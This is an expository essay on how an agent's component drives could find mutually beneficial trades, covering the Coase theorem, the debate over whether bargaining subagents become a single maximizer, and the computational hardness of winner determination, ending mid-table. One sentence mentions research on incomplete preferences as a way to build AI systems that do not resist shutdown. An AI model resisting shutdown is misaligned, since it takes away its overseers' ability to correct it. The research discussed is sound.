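# The computational cost of finding mutually beneficial trades among an agent's component drives

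## What does it mean for an agent's drives to trade?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal or a firm. The usual model gives the agent one set of preferences. Other models split it into several drives (some writers say "subagents"), each with its own preferences and some control over what the agent does. An agent whose behaviour results from several drives acting together is called a composite agent. Its drives may hold things they would prefer to exchange, and the agent as a whole does better when they do. The computation and communication needed to find a good exchange are called the search cost.

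In the one-preference model, the agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent has expected-utility coherence if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility for one fixed utility function. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard conditions on preferences that guarantee such a function exists. One of them is completeness, which requires preferences to rank every pair of options, if only as equally good.

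Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of expected utility theory, inaccurate about real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok kept the other standard axioms and proved that the agent's preferences correspond to a set of utility functions. The agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. If we read each function as a drive, the agent is like a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) models a committee of this sort with two members, an optimistic self and a pessimistic self, where one option beats another only if both assessments favour it.

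This reading is a modelling device. The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences, and an agent can fit that pattern without having any part, in a brain or elsewhere, that corresponds to a particular drive.

Suppose a person has two drives, Rest and Curiosity, and two free hours, one in the morning and one in the evening. Rest values the morning hour at 1 and the evening hour at 3. Curiosity values the morning hour at 3 and the evening hour at 1. Rest starts with the morning hour and Curiosity with the evening hour. There are four ways to divide the hours.

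| Division | Worth to Rest | Worth to Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest has morning, Curiosity has evening (the start) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest has evening, Curiosity has morning (the swap) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rest has both | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Curiosity has both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The swap gives each drive 2 more than it had. A change that makes at least one drive better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement, and an arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The swapped division is Pareto-optimal, and so are the two lopsided ones, since any move away from them makes the favoured drive worse off.

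Many of these models use a veto rule, under which the composite agent changes its situation only if no drive objects. The swap passes this rule. A move from "Rest has both" to "Curiosity has both" fails because Rest objects, and the reverse move fails because Curiosity objects. Both moves still fail if they come with a bonus worth half a point to each drive. An agent that thought the two divisions equally good would switch for any bonus, so this agent isn't indifferent between them. Its choices look like those of an agent with incomplete preferences, which doesn't rank the two divisions.

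A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay *Why Not Subagents?* calls this rule "myopic" because each drive compares the offer only with what the agent holds now. The essay instead lets the drives sign a contract in advance that sets when each will give up its veto, and argues that drives free to do so tend to end up as a single maximizer.

With two drives and two hours, a small table can list every division. If there are three drives and twenty hours, each hour can go to any of the three drives, so there are 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, divisions. The large number of divisions doesn't by itself make the problem hard. If values are additive, meaning that a bundle of hours is worth the sum of its hours' values, the drives can reach the highest total by giving each hour to whichever drive values it most. This requires only sixty values, three for each hour.

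The drives can't settle each hour separately when their values are complementary, meaning that hours are worth more together than apart. Suppose Curiosity needs four consecutive hours to finish an experiment and can do little with three. The best owner of nine o'clock then depends on who gets ten, eleven and twelve. Curiosity also can't describe its values with twenty numbers, one for each hour, because it might receive any of over a million bundles of hours (2^20). How much the drives must communicate becomes a problem in its own right, studied in the field of communication complexity.

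### The Coase theorem

Economists have a benchmark for parties who bargain at no cost, from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase imagined a farmer whose neighbour raises cattle that stray and trample the crops, with a third steer destroying a further $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If the law leaves him free to do damage, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to cut the herd from three to two, so he forgoes $3 by keeping the steer. Because the sum is the same either way, the law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

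George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in 1966. Coase had not meant to write a theorem, and its wording has never settled. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and then gave one that he considers valid. It has two parts:

- If agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will allocate resources efficiently, whoever held the rights at first.
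- If, in addition, there are no wealth effects, they will reach the same allocation whoever held the rights at first.

A wealth effect occurs when how much a party would pay for something depends on how rich it is. Medema also requires that every party have the means to register how much it values a thing. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) distinguishes a "weak" theorem, which makes only the efficiency claim, from a "strong" one, which also makes the invariance claim. The strong version is more fragile, and wealth effects are one of the main reasons.

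The remaining condition is clear rights. Coase pointed out that the parties have nothing to exchange unless they know who is liable, though Medema treats this condition as part of the absence of transaction costs. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) analyzes the theorem formally and concludes that some interpretations are false and one is true if we admit a notion of "ideal exchanges".

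For the two drives, rights specify which drive holds which hour. Suppose Rest starts with both. If it gives Curiosity the morning, Rest loses 1 and Curiosity gains 3, so Rest will refuse unless it gets something in return. Curiosity can offer a side payment, a transfer of something that all drives value equally, and any amount between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. If Curiosity starts with both hours, Rest can buy the evening on the same terms. From every starting point, Rest ends up with the evening and Curiosity with the morning, and the starting point affects only how much each drive benefits. But if Rest starts with both hours and Curiosity has nothing to transfer, Rest keeps both. That outcome is still Pareto-optimal, so the weak theorem holds, but who gets each hour now depends on who held it first.

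Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption". To carry out a transaction, he wrote, someone must find out whom to deal with, tell people that they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up the contract, and check that the other side keeps to it. These operations often cost enough to prevent exchanges that would otherwise take place. In *The Problem of Externality*, Dahlman (1979) grouped the costs by stage of exchange into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. He then argued that the three are really one, since each is a loss caused by lack of information.

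Dahlman's reduction works well for strangers in a market but less well for the twenty-hour problem. Suppose every drive knows every value of every other drive, which is roughly what Medema means by costless information. The best division then follows from facts the drives already have, but they still have to work out which of 3.5 billion divisions it is.

If we stretch the term "transaction cost" to cover this work, the Coase theorem assumes it away along with all other transaction costs. Medema and Zerbe make this argument about a related case, in which a victim of pollution could spend $15 on a change that would leave it $20 better off, but the first dollar buys no improvement. A victim that judges each step by its immediate return never starts. Medema and Zerbe answer that a victim certain of the final result would take the first step, so the failure comes from imperfect information and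 doesn't refute the theorem. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that we can't use the theorem to estimate how much work it would take to acquire the missing knowledge.

Medema recommends using the theorem as a benchmark and examining what happens when one loosens its assumptions. Studying search cost loosens only the assumption that calculation and communication are free. The drives still report their values honestly, keep their agreements without enforcement, and never stall to get a larger share. These assumptions are generous, since much of the debate that Medema and Zerbe survey concerns parties who don't know one another's values and can gain by exaggerating their own. Drives that lied and stalled would face the same calculation with worse data, so any difficulty for honest drives would also be a difficulty for them.

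### Measuring how hard a search is

Computational complexity theory measures how the resources a computer needs to solve a problem, usually time, grow with the problem's size. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality to argue for applying this measure to agents that form groups and share gains. Realistic agents can't spend unlimited resources on reasoning, so the difficulty of computing a solution affects whether they could use it.

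The main dividing line is whether a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Checking every division does not, because each extra hour to be divided triples the work. A computer that checks a billion divisions a second needs about three and a half seconds to check every division of twenty hours, more than two days for thirty hours, and about 385 years for forty. In the same time, a computer a hundred times faster could check the divisions of only four more hours, while a method whose steps grow with the square of the input could handle ten times as many hours.

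For many problems, nobody has found a method much better than a search whose running time grows this quickly, and complexity theory offers an explanation. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. "Is there a division worth at least 100 in total?" is in NP because, if one drive proposes a division, the others need only add up what it is worth to each drive. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved, so every hardness result that rests on it is conditional.

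NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on every input. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018), a survey of how to design auctions and similar rules, calls this "not a death sentence". In some applications, though not all, the inputs that come up in practice are fairly easy. For instance, when no two drives want the same hours, dividing the day takes no search, even if the general problem is NP-hard. An NP-hardness result for drives therefore leaves open how often a given agent will meet a hard case, which depends on what its drives want.

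The other option is to accept a division that may fall short of the best. An approximation ratio is the share of the best possible total value that a method guarantees on every input. A method with a ratio of one half will find a division worth at least 30 whenever the best is worth 60, and it may do far better on most inputs.

Such guarantees may not be enough when each drive has a veto, because they cover the total and not the individual drives. In the two-hour example the best total is 6, so a method that guarantees half the best total could return "Rest has both", worth 4. Curiosity would fall from 1 to 0 and object. Rest could compensate Curiosity with a side payment and still gain, because the total has risen from 2 to 4. But if the drives already hold a division worth 40 out of a possible 60, the same method may return one worth 30, and no side payment could make every drive accept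 it.

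## Would drives that bargain freely become a single maximizer?

Under the veto rule, a composite agent can refuse two changes that together would benefit every drive, because each change on its own makes some drive worse off. In the essay *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth proposed such a committee of drives with vetoes as a better model of many systems than a single maximizer. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that the committee would turn itself into a single maximizer.

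### Why nobody can pump a committee for money

The usual argument for orderly preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A trader can sell it B for A and a cent, then C for B and a cent, then A for C and a cent. The agent ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

A committee whose members each have a utility function can't be money-pumped, because no chain of trades that passes every veto can bring it back to where it started with less money. Wentworth also relied on the converse, that any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match those of some committee. We can represent each option as a point in a space with one axis for each member, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on every axis. Some preferences need only two axes and others need more. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved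 a similar theorem for preferences over gambles.

Wentworth's main example was a market. Traders don't accept trades that hurt them, so an outsider can't pump the market for money. But whether the market will trade mushrooms for peppers depends on whether the traders who like peppers or the traders who like mushrooms hold the wealth, so no utility function over the market's total stock of goods describes its behaviour.

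### Passing up certain gains

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, and later wrote up their argument as a stylized dialogue. The argument depends on the difference between weak and strong efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain.

Suppose an outsider offers two trades to a market made up of Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market takes neither. Taking both would have left it with 2 more peppers and the same number of mushrooms. Wentworth concluded that a group of maximizers isn't itself a maximizer.

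Soares replied that competent people wouldn't behave like this. Alice and Bob would accept both trades, Alice would hand Bob a pepper, and each would be one pepper better off. They don't always need a side payment. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

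Wentworth objected that the parties can't just choose whatever raises total utility, because utilities have no common scale. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, her choices stay the same but the total changes. Soares agreed that utility functions alone don't settle how to combine the parties, and said we also need to know, for example, what each considers fair.

In the dialogue, Wentworth largely concedes the point about competent parties but maintains his claim about existing systems. He points out that the pancreas and the thalamus aren't going to start trading ATP (the molecule that carries energy in cells) on the side. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, and he limits his own claim to gains "that you can easily point out". That includes Alice and Bob's two trades, but not a gain hidden among 3.5 billion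 divisions of twenty hours.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell generalize Soares's reply. In their example, they play the two drives and must share one pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least.

| Topping | Utility to David | Utility to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a pizza and get a few offers, say three, to exchange their current pizza for one with a random topping. Either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they trade mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes the reverse, so the pair has no preference between those two toppings. The pair also has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, because David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni and John vetoes the reverse.

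No utility function fits the pair's preferences if we treat a missing preference as a tie. Mushroom and anchovy would then have equal utility, as would anchovy and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would too. But the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The same problem arises whenever an agent prefers B to A and doesn't rank a third state C against either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete.

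Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Each is worse off after the trade he no longer vetoes, but the two trades together take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want.

Whether both gain depends on how often each kind of opening comes up. Suppose they expect 0.1 openings to go from mushroom to anchovy and 0.3 to go from anchovy to pepperoni over all the offers. If both always waive their vetoes, David gains 2 on the 0.1 openings and loses 1 on the 0.3 openings, so he ends up 0.1 worse off and won't sign. The contract therefore has David waive his veto only with some probability, decided by a random draw at signing. If he waives it a third as often as John, they expect 0.1 exchanges into anchovy and 0.1 out of it.

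| Contract | Expected change for David | Expected change for John |
|---|---|---|
| Both always waive | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| John always waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The second contract leaves the probability of anchovy unchanged and moves 0.1 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. This way of choosing the contract's probability works whatever the exact utilities are, as long as both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom. With the utilities in the table, any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 would leave both better off. John wants a high one and David a low one, so they can bargain over which to use.

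The arithmetic assumes that the contract doesn't change how often the openings occur, but it would. Once John waives his veto, the pair holds anchovy more often and mushroom less often, so the 0.1 and the 0.3 both shift. Wentworth and Lorell's general argument allows for this. The frequency of anchovy rises continuously as John waives more often and falls continuously as David does. If anchovy becomes more common than before the contract when only John waives, and less common when both always waive, then some probability of David waiving between 0 and 1 must leave its frequency unchanged. If anchovy becomes more common even when both always waive, David waives every time and John lowers his probability instead. The argument proves that a suitable probability exists but doesn't give its value.

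### From one contract to a single ranking

Whenever an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract therefore benefits every drive. Wentworth and Lorell then show that a utility function can represent preferences that aren't strongly incomplete. Suppose the agent prefers P to Q and doesn't rank Q against R. It must rank P against R, because otherwise P, Q and R would form a strongly incomplete triple. It can't prefer R to P, because it would then prefer R to Q as well. So it prefers P to R. Repeating this step sorts the states into groups, where the agent ranks any two groups but has no preference between states in the same group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

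In the pizza example, the one contract is enough. If the draw leaves David with his veto, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but every other topping is now above both or below both, so a utility function can give the two the same number.

With more states, preferences may contain many strongly incomplete triples. Wentworth and Lorell don't say which ranking the drives would reach in that case. They argue that, if arbitrary contracts are allowed, the drives will keep improving their contract until no strongly incomplete triple remains. The only exception they see is "some kind of bargaining breakdown". A commenter observed that after one randomized contract the agent may still refuse exchanges that would have led to something better. Wentworth replied that the argument needs only one improving contract to exist, since an agent that could still improve hasn't settled.

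The result is also weaker than expected-utility coherence, which requires further conditions on gambles. One is independence, meaning that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which the agent prefers. When a commenter raised this, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into independence much.

### Thornley's Caprice Rule

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly to answer Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley had argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. He also wrote the comment on *Why Not Subagents?* in which he calls the veto rule "myopic" and rejects the assumption that an agent with incomplete preferences must follow it.

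His alternative is the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any sequence if another available one gives a result at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it can trade it for anchovy and then trade anchovy for pepperoni. The rule forbids keeping the mushroom, since pepperoni is better for both. It allows stopping at anchovy or going on to pepperoni, so the pair avoids the worse result without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

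Wentworth answered that the rule requires the agent to know which trades are coming. When John and David are offered anchovy, they don't yet know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley extended the rule to cover this uncertainty by treating the exchange as a gamble. With the pizza utilities, suppose there is an even chance of a later pepperoni offer, which the pair would accept. David then expects 2.5 from taking the anchovy and 1 from keeping the mushroom, while John expects 2 either way, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom. If the chance is below one half, John expects less from taking the anchovy than from keeping the mushroom, and the rule allows either choice.

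This answers Wentworth's objection as long as the agent has probabilities for its future offers. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the idea with a rule for choosing among whole plans. It separates "unexploitability", which protects an agent from forced money pumps, from the stronger "opportunism", which also rules out forgoing sure gains. This resembles the distinction between weak and strong efficiency.

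Another commenter suspected that the Caprice Rule gradually completes the agent's preferences anyway, because each arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Thornley agreed that this could happen, though perhaps only after a very long time. He also acknowledged the unsolved problem that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep them, because filling a gap doesn't lead it to do anything it currently disprefers.

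The rule removes the need for a contract, but the agent still has to search for a plan. With twenty offers to accept or refuse, it has about a million sequences of answers to compare, and even more plans if later answers can depend on which offers turn up.

### Short-sighted agents

Thornley then argued that if an agent can see the available sequences of trades, it can follow the Caprice Rule and doesn't need to complete its preferences. If it can't see them, it doesn't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley compares such an agent to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and doubts that we should call its behaviour a dominated strategy.

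Wentworth and Lorell had noticed a related oddity in their own set-up, where the drives look ahead when they sign the contract but then judge each offer by its immediate result. They suggest two ways around it. The drives could value a state by what it is likely to lead to, or the foresight could come from a designer, evolution or an AI system's training process, which would set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could gain by setting preferences this way. He adds that this changes the conclusion, because the agent no longer completes its own preferences, and a designer who wanted them incomplete could leave them that way.

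I think the dilemma misses the case that matters most for search cost, where an agent can look ahead and know that better sequences probably exist without knowing which they are. Its ignorance then does give it a reason to search further or to sign a contract that covers cases it hasn't examined. Whether a trade it still fails to find counts against its coherence is a separate question.

### Differing beliefs, irreversible choices and the cost of dealing

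The pizza contract also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. Suppose John still expects 0.1 openings from mushroom to anchovy, but David expects only 0.02, and both expect 0.3 from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains only if he waives his veto less than 13% as often as John waives his, and John gains only if David waives more than 17% as often, so no pair of probabilities benefits both. Wentworth and Lorell concede the point, but suggest that people who disagree about the future can also bet with each other or sell each other insurance, which might make the argument work. Those deals would give the drives more kinds of contract to search through.

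Another commenter raised irreversible choices. Suppose that John is in prison and David is dead. A contract like the pizza one would move them to a state where John is dead and David is alive, and then to one where John is free and David is dead, which is better than the starting point. But neither move is possible, because each requires bringing someone back to life. Others in the discussion pointed out that irreversibility matters here only because it gives some trades a probability of zero. Wentworth agreed that the argument can fail in that case. The weaker conclusion is that the drives can add a preference about a trade that never comes up, but are indifferent between doing so and not.

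A further comment raised the possibility that the drives might dislike the process of making deals, including the effort of coordinating and the use of random draws, and so prefer to stay as they are. The pizza contract is worth 0.1 to each drive, so a drive that would give up 0.2 to avoid the negotiation does better by its own utility function if it refuses. The drives then don't reach a single ranking, but they pass up no net gain. Wentworth and Lorell touch on the effort of making deals when they discuss financial markets, where they suggest that a third party could arrange the contract for a share of the gains. They expect most of the work to lie in designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and in marketing them.

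### Finding the contract

All of this assumes that the drives know where a contract would help. To find out, they must look for three states A, B and C such that they agree in preferring B to A and don't rank C against either. The simplest method is to check every triple. With five toppings there are 60 ways to fill the three places, and only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, in that order, qualifies. With n states the number of checks grows roughly as n^3, which is polynomial. A thousand states require about a billion checks, which take about a second at a billion checks per second.

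But n is the number of states, which doubles with each yes/no feature added to their description. Twenty such features give about a million states and 10^18 triples, which would take more than thirty years to check at that speed. Checking the triples for the 3.5 billion divisions of twenty hours among three drives would take over a trillion years.

The drives may need less work than these figures imply. They can gain from the first triple they find, and if triples are common, they may find one quickly by trying states at random. A better method, such as sorting the states first, could also avoid checking every triple. But the drives become a single maximizer only when no triple remains, and to confirm this from a list of states they must at least read the list. With sixty features the list has about 10^18 entries, so reading it takes about as long as checking every triple with twenty features.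 To avoid reading the whole list, the drives would have to use some pattern in their values, such as additivity.

After finding a triple, the drives still need a forecast of the offers to set the probabilities. Suppose David waives his veto a third of the time, as in the contract above, but the openings from mushroom to anchovy turn out to number 0.04 instead of 0.1. He gains 0.08 from them and loses 0.1 on the anchovy-to-pepperoni side, so the contract makes him worse off. The forecast must also account for every other contract the drives have signed, since each one changes which states they pass through. If the drives value states by what they lead to, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend, each drive needs a value for every state at every point in time and must revise those values when it learns something new.

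Thornley's comment describes an agent that doesn't rank A against B. Half the time, choosing B would let it later trade B for an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would let it later trade A for an improved B. Whichever option the agent always chooses, it misses an improved version of that option half the time. Committing in advance to either one lowers this risk only if the agent can tell which offer is more likely.

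## How hard is it to find the best deal?

When drives can make side payments, moving to any division with a higher total value can be made a Pareto improvement, because the drives that gain can compensate those that lose. A composite agent whose drives find every beneficial deal must therefore reach a division with the highest total value. Auction researchers call the problem of finding such a division winner determination. Given offers on bundles of items, the task is to choose which to accept so that the total value is as high as possible and no item is sold twice.

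### A four-item example

Suppose three drives want to divide four items, a, b, c and d. Each drive lists the bundles it wants and how much it values each one, and it can receive at most one bundle.

| Drive | Offers |
|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 5 for ab, 7 for bc, 6 for cd |
| Drive 2 | 7 for ad, 8 for acd |
| Drive 3 | 5 for b, 12 for abcd |

Each drive may also get nothing, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations to consider. In 24 of them, some item goes to two drives. The best of the other twelve gives bc to drive 1 and ad to drive 2, for a total of 14. Giving acd to drive 2 and b to drive 3 totals 13. The largest single offer, drive 3's 12 for everything, is 2 less than the best total.

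Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, write the problem as an integer program, which maximizes a sum whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each offer has a variable x that equals 1 if the drives accept the offer and 0 if they don't. In the example, the drives maximize

5x(ab) + 7x(bc) + 6x(cd) + 7x(ad) + 8x(acd) + 5x(b) + 12x(abcd)

under these constraints:

- Item a goes out at most once: x(ab) + x(ad) + x(acd) + x(abcd) ≤ 1
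- Item b goes out at most once: x(ab) + x(bc) + x(b) + x(abcd) ≤ 1
- Item c goes out at most once: x(bc) + x(cd) + x(acd) + x(abcd) ≤ 1
- Item d goes out at most once: x(cd) + x(ad) + x(acd) + x(abcd) ≤ 1
- Drive 1 gets at most one offer: x(ab) + x(bc) + x(cd) ≤ 1
- Drive 2 gets at most one offer: x(ad) + x(acd) ≤ 1
- Drive 3 gets at most one offer: x(b) + x(abcd) ≤ 1

### The reduction from set packing

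Winner determination is NP-hard because it includes an older NP-hard problem, set packing, as a special case. Set packing is the problem of finding the largest number of sets in a collection, no two of which share an element. It becomes winner determination if each element is an item and each set is a drive that offers 1 for exactly the items in that set. For instance, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} become three drives that each want two of four items. The best total is 2, because the drives that want {1, 2} and {3, 4} don't compete with each other, but the drive that wants {2, 3} competes with both.

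Each drive has a single offer, so the limit of one offer per drive has no effect, and a division worth k corresponds to k sets, no two of which share an element. A polynomial-time method for winner determination would therefore also solve set packing in polynomial time. The question "is there a division worth at least k?" is both in NP and NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

Finding the best deal can be hard even when each drive's wants are simple. Lehmann and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard when every offer is worth 1 and covers exactly three items, every item appears in exactly two offers, and no drive makes more than one offer. Each drive then needs three items and competes with only one other drive for each. The problem is hard because these claims interlock across many drives.

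Finding the best deal is easier when an agent has only a few drives. If three drives each list 1,000 offers and at most one offer from each can be accepted, there are about a billion combinations, which a computer can check in about a second. With a fixed number of drives, checking every combination takes polynomial time in the length of the lists. But the lists may be very long, since a drive that values twenty different hours might place a value on each of a million bundles. A drive could instead describe its values with a short rule, but then the problem is NP-hard even with two drives.

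Lehmann and colleagues prove that finding the best division of items among drives is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 10 and the target is 15. Drive 1 values four items at 3, 5, 8 and 10. Drive 2 values each item at twice as much, but never values its bundle at more than 30 in total. If drive 2 gets the items that drive 1 values at 5 and 10, its bundle is worth exactly 30 to it, drive 1 keeps items worth 11, and the total is 41. If the numbers for drive 2's items add up to 13, the total is 39, and if they add up to 16, it is 40. The total reaches 41 only if they add up to 15, so anyone who can find the best division can also solve the knapsack problem.

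This kind of hardness depends on large numbers. When the values are small whole numbers, an algorithm can solve the two-drive problem quickly by building a table of every sum that drive 2's items could reach.

### Caps and complementary values

Without the cap, both drives would have additive values and the problem would be easy. The cap makes an item's value depend on what else the drive holds, which is enough to make the exact problem NP-hard even without complementary values, where an item is worth more alongside others than alone. Complementary values also rule out a good approximation.

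If having more items never makes an extra item worth more to a drive, a simple procedure guarantees at least half the best total. It hands out items one at a time, each time making the assignment that adds the most value. In the capped example, it gives drive 2 the item numbered 10, then either the 5 or the 8, and the total is 41 or 38 depending on how it breaks the tie.

The same procedure does badly on the four-item example, where values are complementary. It first gives b, the only item worth anything alone, to drive 3 for a value of 5. No other single item then adds value for any drive, so the procedure has no basis for assigning the rest, and the total value so far is 5 out of a possible 14.

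Lehmann and colleagues use a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 1999 to derive a limit on all fast methods for the general case of complementary values. For m items, l offers and any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a factor of min(l^(1−ε), m^(1/2−ε)) of the best. If there are plenty of offers, no fast method can therefore guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total. The limit applies even if every offer is worth 1 and every item appears in at most two offers.

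The result assumes that NP ≠ ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that a randomized method can solve without error in polynomial time on average. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and is also unproved.

A simple rule almost reaches the limit when a drive may win any number of its offers. It ranks the offers by value divided by the square root of the number of items requested, then accepts each one that doesn't conflict with an earlier choice. With m items for sale, this guarantees at least 1/√m of the best total, which is about 22% for twenty items and 1% for ten thousand. In the four-item example, the offer of 12 for everything has the highest score, at 6, so the rule accepts it and stops. That is much better than the guarantee, but drives that rely on the rule would miss the deal worth 14.

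### Structures that keep the search easy

If there are few items, the drives can find the exact best deal however many offers there are. They work out the best way to share out every small subset of the items, then use those answers for larger subsets until they reach the full set. The work grows as 3^m, where m is the number of items, so it takes seconds for twenty items and centuries for forty. If each drive can have only one offer accepted, the calculation can add one drive at a time, which multiplies the work by the number of drives.

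With more items, the difficulty depends on which bundles the drives want. Sandholm, in *Optimal Winner Determination Algorithms*, and Lehmann and colleagues describe several restrictions that make the problem solvable in polynomial time. Most of these restrictions work only if a drive may win any combination of its offers that don't share an item.

| Each offer covers | A drive may win several offers | A drive may win only one offer |
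|---|---|---|
| One item | Trivial | Polynomial |
| At most two items | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Neighbouring items in a line | Polynomial | NP-complete, even with three offers per drive |
| A connected piece of a tree | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| At most three items | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When each offer covers at most two items, the items can be drawn as points and each two-item offer as a line between two points. The best division is then the most valuable set of lines that share no endpoints. A method that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds this set in time that grows with the cube of the number of offers.

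Hours of the day form a line, so a drive that wants an unbroken stretch of time makes an offer on consecutive hours. Suppose the drives already know the best total value for the hours up to each time before noon. To find the best total up to noon, they compare leaving the last hour unused with accepting each offer that ends at noon, adding that offer's value to the best total up to its start. Repeating this step for each hour gives the best total for the whole day, and the drives consider each offer only once.

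This method works for Curiosity's four-hour experiment if Curiosity would be glad to run two experiments in a day. If it wants only one, and would take any of several time slots, each drive must be limited to one winning offer, and a fast solution is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also fails when an offer covers two separate stretches, such as an hour at nine and another at four, even if drives may win several offers.

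A tree generalizes the line by allowing branches. Treewidth measures how far the network of connections among items is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and rises as more loops interlock. If every offer covers a connected piece of the network, the time to find the best division is exponential only in the treewidth. An agent can therefore quickly find the best division of thousands of items if each item interacts with few others and the interactions form few loops.

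### When the drives already hold something

Bidders in an auction don't yet own the items for sale. But drives usually start with something, as Rest did when it held both hours, and may want to trade one bundle for another. A market where participants both offer and request bundles is called a combinatorial exchange.

We can adapt the integer program to exchanges by having each offer list the items the drive would take and the items it would give up. An offer's value may be negative if the drive needs compensation. For each item, the accepted requests must not exceed the accepted supplies. Any auction becomes an exchange if we add one participant who gives away all the items for nothing, so finding the best deal in an exchange is also NP-hard, and the same limit on approximation applies.

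This version assumes free disposal, the right to leave items unused. Without free disposal, accepted requests must equal accepted supplies for every item. Sandholm, Suri, Gilpin and Levine proved in 2002 that even deciding whether a feasible set of offers exists is then NP-complete.

Even finding a feasible trade can be hard when every chore one drive gives up must be taken on by another. Suppose one drive offers to give up thirty chores, but only all together, and every other offer is to take on a specific set of three. Apart from doing nothing, a deal is feasible only if ten of those offers cover all thirty chores without overlap. Deciding whether ten such offers exist is an instance of the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. If chores could be left undone, the drives could accept the first offer alone, so finding a feasible deal would be trivial, though finding the best one would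 still be hard.

### How solvers search

Programs that solve winner determination exactly use branch and bound. The solver picks an offer and splits the problem into two cases, one where it accepts the offer and one where it rejects it. It then splits each case again on another offer. With seven offers, this could produce 2^7 = 128 cases. The solver avoids most of them by calculating an upper bound for each case, a total that the case can't exceed. If the bound is no higher than the best total found so far, the solver discards the case without splitting it further.

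The earliest specialized solvers computed a simple bound by dividing each offer's value evenly among its items. An item can't contribute more than its largest share in any remaining offer. In the four-item example, a contributes at most 3.5 (from ad), b at most 5, c at most 3.5 (from bc) and d at most 3.5, so the total is at most 15.5.

| Case | Value so far | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
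| Start | 0 | 15.5 | Split on abcd |
| Accept abcd | 12 | 12 | Best so far is 12 |
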